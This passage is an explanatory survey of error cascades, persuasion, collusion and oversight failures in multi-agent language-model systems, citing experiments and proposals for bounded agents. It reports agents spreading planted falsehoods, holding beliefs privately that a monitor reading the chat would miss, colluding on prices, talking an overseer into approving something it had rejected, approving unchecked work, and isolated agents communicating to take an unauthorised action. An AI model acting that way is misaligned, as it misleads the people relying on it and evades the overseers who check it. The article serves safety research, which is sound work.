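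Mizutaka and Yakubo did not test a network divided into modules. Under their assumptions, separate networks of 100 parts would rarely have a cascade, but links between them could pass load in either direction and have the mixed effects that Brummitt and colleagues found. Their model also leaves out repairs during a cascade. If a system can restart a failed part before the others have to take over its work, the maximum size could be much larger, or there might be no maximum.

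## Errors and failures in groups of AI agents

Unlike a failed power station, which stops supplying electricity and is soon noticed, an AI agent that makes a mistake usually keeps working, and other agents may build on the mistake. Researchers have found such failures in records of ordinary work and have provoked them in experiments. The evidence for conflict and collusion among agents comes mostly from simulations and simpler software, so the more serious forms of both are still predictions.

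### Failures in ordinary work

The best-known study of ordinary failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Mert Cemri and colleagues. Six people started without a fixed list of failures and read about 150 records of agent teams doing tasks such as programming and mathematics. They revised their definitions until their separate labels for the same records mostly agreed, and ended up with 14 types of failure in three groups. A language model then applied the definitions to a collection of more than 1,600 records, as Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Spark to Fire*. The table shows the shares from the first version of the study.

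| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | An agent repeats a step that it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores or withholds information that another one needs |
| Verification and stopping | 21% | An agent approves a chess program after checking only that the code compiles |

These are shares of the failures, not of the tasks. Cemri and colleagues did not compare the teams with single agents, which can also repeat a step or skip a check. Only failures in the middle group clearly require more than one agent, so the study does not show that dividing the work caused most of the failures.

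Clearer roles raised the success rate of one of the teams, a simulated software company called ChatDev, from 25 to 34 percent on a set of programming tasks. Letting the work end only when a senior agent was satisfied with the reviews raised it to 41 percent. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of the simpler mistakes.

### How a false statement gains support

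Suppose an agent writes that a supplier's contract ends in March, when it ends in May. A second agent reads this and writes a plan based on the March date. A third sees the date in both the original message and the plan, and takes the plan as confirmation. A fourth then writes in a summary that several agents have confirmed the date, although it came only from the first agent's mistake.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this sequence in general terms. Agents use one another's output as premises, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and the system stores the claim and uses it again. Storage makes the mistake harder to remove, because an agent can read the wrong date from a shared file again after every agent in the conversation has accepted the right one.

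The false confirmation can be very misleading. Suppose that each agent is right about such dates 80% of the time, and that March had a 50% chance of being correct before any agent spoke. After one agent says March, the odds in favour of March are 4 to 1. Five independent statements would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but if four of the agents copied the first, the odds are still only 4 to 1.

Now another agent, which reads the contract correctly 99 percent of the time, opens it and sees "May". If the agent knows that the five statements have one source, it should give March a probability of about 4 percent. If it treats them as independent, it will still be 91 percent sure of March. Copies of one claim can therefore outweigh the original document unless the system tracks where each claim came from.

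### Experiments with a persistent false claim

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tested how far a false claim spreads. Ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds in a shared chat. After each round, the experimenters privately asked each agent for its answer. When no agent had instructions to mislead the others, 0.6 percent of the agents ended with the false answer. When one agent kept asserting it, 44.8 percent of the others did, and with three such agents, 60.5 percent did. These are averages over six models and three sets of questions.

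The agents that adopted the false answer seem to have helped it spread. With three misleading agents, each remaining agent had a 9 percent chance of adopting the answer in a given round if none of the other ordinary agents held it, and 66 percent if five or more did. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because a more believable false answer will convince more agents early on and is also more likely to convince the next one.

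We can't tell from this experiment whether the false belief would have kept growing by itself, because the misleading agents repeated their claim in every round. The belief's spread also levelled off quickly, with about 80 percent of the eventual conversions in place after four rounds. A better test of instability in the strict sense would be to silence the misleading agents after the first round and see whether the belief died away.

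Having more peers did little to protect agents from a misleading one. On the same questions, the misleading agent convinced 45.6 percent of agents in one-to-one conversations and 39.3 percent in the group of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. Its share of the messages fell from half in the pair to a tenth in the group. Agents that still had the right answer explicitly rejected the false one in only 62 percent of their turns. Being right at first did not guarantee resistance either. Two models each had 85 percent of the facts in one set right, but under pressure from three misleading agents, one gave up a quarter of those facts and the other gave up four-fifths.

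### Sparse, dense and central networks

Unlike Huang and colleagues, other researchers have varied who could read whose messages. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), Niu, Shu and Zhao seeded a false report among six copies of Grok 4.3. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulations in which one agent tried to persuade the others to support a policy. Xie and colleagues introduced a false statement into teams with a central hub, either at the hub or at one of the workers.

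| Experiment | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Six agents in a ring | 20% of the others adopted the report |
| Niu and colleagues | Six agents, each linked to four others | 33% adopted it |
| Niu and colleagues | Six agents, all linked | 33% adopted it |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Four sparser networks of 18 to 42 agents | 69–83% moved towards the persuader |
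| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | One dense network in the same size range | 22–52% moved towards the persuader |
| Xie and colleagues | Hub and workers, error starts at the hub | 100% adoption |
| Xie and colleagues | Hub and workers, error starts at a worker | 10–16% adoption |

The sparse network did better than the dense one in the test with Grok, but the test's design limited how badly the dense one could do. Each copy had its own source of information, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent, and the false report had a stated reliability of 80 percent. The copies followed these numbers exactly, so only the two with the least reliable sources could believe the report. On average, they made up a third of the agents that had not started it. Full connection could not raise the average share of believers above a third, while in the ring a copy with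 a good source could stop the report from reaching the copies behind it. The comparison also used only 12 questions.

In Niu and colleagues' more general theory, a false claim dies out if each agent that adopts it convinces fewer than one other on average, a condition of the same kind as the small-gain theorem. More links make this condition harder to meet, but agents also need links to correct their own mistakes by comparing answers. In one example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time, and each needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. If an agent has about a 4 percent chance of convincing each neighbour before it corrects itself, the claim dies out when agents have fewer than 25 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If the chance is 8 percent, the limit is 12 neighbours, and no network meets both.

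The upper limit and May's size limit both assume that an extra link doesn't weaken the others. If every agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, the number of links doesn't affect whether a claim starts to spread.

In the persuasion experiment, the dense network resisted the persuader better than the sparser networks did, perhaps because its agents saw more posts from their peers, which left less room in their limited feeds for the persuader's posts. When a second persuader argued the opposite case, the pattern reversed, with 49 to 68 percent of agents in the dense network moving towards the first persuader, compared with 37 to 55 percent in the sparser ones. Density may not have caused either result, because the experiment included only one dense network and agents' starting opinions depended on their positions in it. But the experiment is evidence against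 the idea that sparse networks are always safer.

Sparse links also failed to contain errors when Xie and colleagues tested software for building teams of agents. They gave the agent that started the work instructions containing an outdated notice about where some data had moved. The error eventually reached every agent in five of the six software packages. The packages included chains, hubs and fully connected groups, and some had an agent that reviewed the work. In a chain, the error only took longer to spread. This is not instability in the strict sense, because a one-way chain has no feedback.

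Mistakes by workers usually stopped at the central hub, but a mistake by the hub itself reached all the workers. The first finding agrees with Kim and colleagues' estimate that error amplification was lower in centralised teams (4.4) than in independent ones (17.2).

### Checking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues also tested a program that screens messages between agents without changing who talks to whom. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program returns the message to its sender for correction. It can check uncertain claims against outside evidence or pass them on marked as unverified. The table shows averages for three teams into which the experimenters had introduced false claims.

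| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Screening, uncertain claims only marked | 89% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Screening, uncertain claims from central agents checked | 93% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Screening, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 57,600 | 218 |

Most of the benefit comes from the screening that uses the fewest tokens, which checks uncertain claims only from central agents. Checking every uncertain claim nearly doubles the number of tokens but adds only one percentage point. The program also has to block the false claims it detects. In a separate test, a version that detected them but let them through kept the final result clean in only 3 percent of runs, about the same as no screening.

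Screening works best when the system already has reliable facts to compare claims with. The experimenters built a knowledge base for this purpose, but a team working on a new problem may not have one. A checker that every message passes through is also a kind of hub, so if it confirms a false claim, all the agents may trust that claim.

### Why debate may leave a mistake in place

Debate is a form of checking that uses fewer resources. Agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Anchan and Sen cite a 2025 proof by Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li that, under its assumptions, debate does not change the agents' expected belief in the right answer.

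One way to picture the proof is to represent an agent's belief as a bag of five balls, three for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 percent of the time. When it hears another agent's answer, it adds a ball for that answer. If the other agent has the same belief, the share of balls for the right answer has a 60 percent chance of rising to 4/6 and a 40 percent chance of falling to 3/6. The average share is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, or 60 percent, which is unchanged.

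The average stays the same because the agents count answers without judging them. Debate can improve accuracy if right answers come with more convincing arguments than wrong ones, as they may when anyone can check a proof. Choi and colleagues found that on seven sets of questions, majority voting produced most of the gain that people attribute to debate.

Debating before a vote can remove the benefit of voting. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 68 percent of the time. If they first debate until they all agree, and the debate does not change their expected belief, their unanimous answer is right only 60 percent of the time.

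Agents that share a model also share some mistakes, and in a debate none of them has a reason to object to a mistake they all make. Liu and colleagues, cited by Anchan and Sen, found that correlated errors make debate converge on those errors.

An agent that runs on a different model may object to a wrong answer that the others would accept. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) compares groups in which one agent argued for wrong answers. In every setting, agents abandoned right answers less often when the group also included an honest agent from another model family. But Kim and colleagues' mixed teams sometimes did worse because they included a weaker model.

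Outside evidence adds information that none of the agents had, so it can lower the minimum error that Ao and colleagues describe. Running a program, for example, can reveal an error that every agent missed when reading the code. If developers can do only one, checking the original source is therefore usually better than holding a second round of debate.

### Conflict and collusion

The agents in a debate may want the same result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also considers agents that work for different people or have different goals. Besides poor coordination, it describes how agents may come into conflict and leave everyone worse off, or may collude when people are relying on them to compete or to check one another.

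In a 2024 simulation of conflict over shared resources, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of five language-model agents fish in the same lake. Each month the agents decided how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best model avoided a collapse in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

A small excess is enough to empty the lake. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 tonnes remain and the stock returns to 100. If each catches 11 tonnes, the stock falls to 90 after one month, 70 after two and 30 after three, and the agents then catch the rest. The shortage grows from 10 to 30 to 70 tonnes, so the system is unstable in the strict sense unless the agents cut their catches in time. Each agent may be following its own instructions, so checking the agents one at a time could miss the problem.

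Evidence from a real market suggests that pricing software much simpler than a language model can collude. After German petrol stations began to use such software, profit margins in areas with two competing stations rose only where both had adopted it. Language models have also learned to keep prices high in simulated markets without instructions to collude. The agents did not have to exchange messages, because each could see the other's prices. Removing direct links between agents may therefore do little to prevent collusion if they can still observe one another's actions.

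Agents that supervise others can also fail. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that every model they tested could get an overseeing agent to approve something the overseer had earlier rejected. Hammond and colleagues' larger concern is that advanced agents could do such things on a scale that affects whole markets or countries. They base this prediction on small experiments and on the behaviour of people and simpler programs.

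### The case for bounded agents

Some researchers think the best response to these risks is to divide AI systems more deliberately. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems from agents with strict limits on their abilities, information and permissions. For example, no single agent in a company should be able to read private data, open untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. An attacker who misled one agent through a web page could not then use that agent to steal the data.

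The limits would also make the agents easier to test, since a tester could check each one against a short description of what it may do. If something went wrong, investigators could look for the responsible agent and change it without rebuilding the whole system. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system would have less general ability per unit of computation than a single large model, but they consider the loss worthwhile because it makes dangerous abilities easier to restrict.

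Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that large populations of agents will need institutions similar to courts, which work because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. But giving agents separate roles does not guarantee independent judgement if they all run on the same model.

Hyland and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. A group of simple agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict from how each member behaves alone. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, need broad ability. The planning skills that make an agent useful can also make it dangerous. An orchestrator that sees everything and directs every agent could recreate a single powerful system, so they suggest limiting its authority and having several orchestrators check one another.

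Their answer to unpredictable groups is that people can monitor the messages between agents, whereas the internal signals of a large model are hard to interpret. The experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that monitoring the messages is not enough. With three misleading agents in the chat, the others gave the false answer in private after 52 percent of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 20 percent. Someone who read only the chat would have missed most of the change. Asking agents for their answers in private would help, but it adds computation at every step.

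The proposal also depends on agents staying within their limits. METR reported in August 2026 that, in an incident at OpenAI the month before, agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another on a large scale, and many had joined in an unauthorised action. The separation designed into a system may therefore not last once the system is running.
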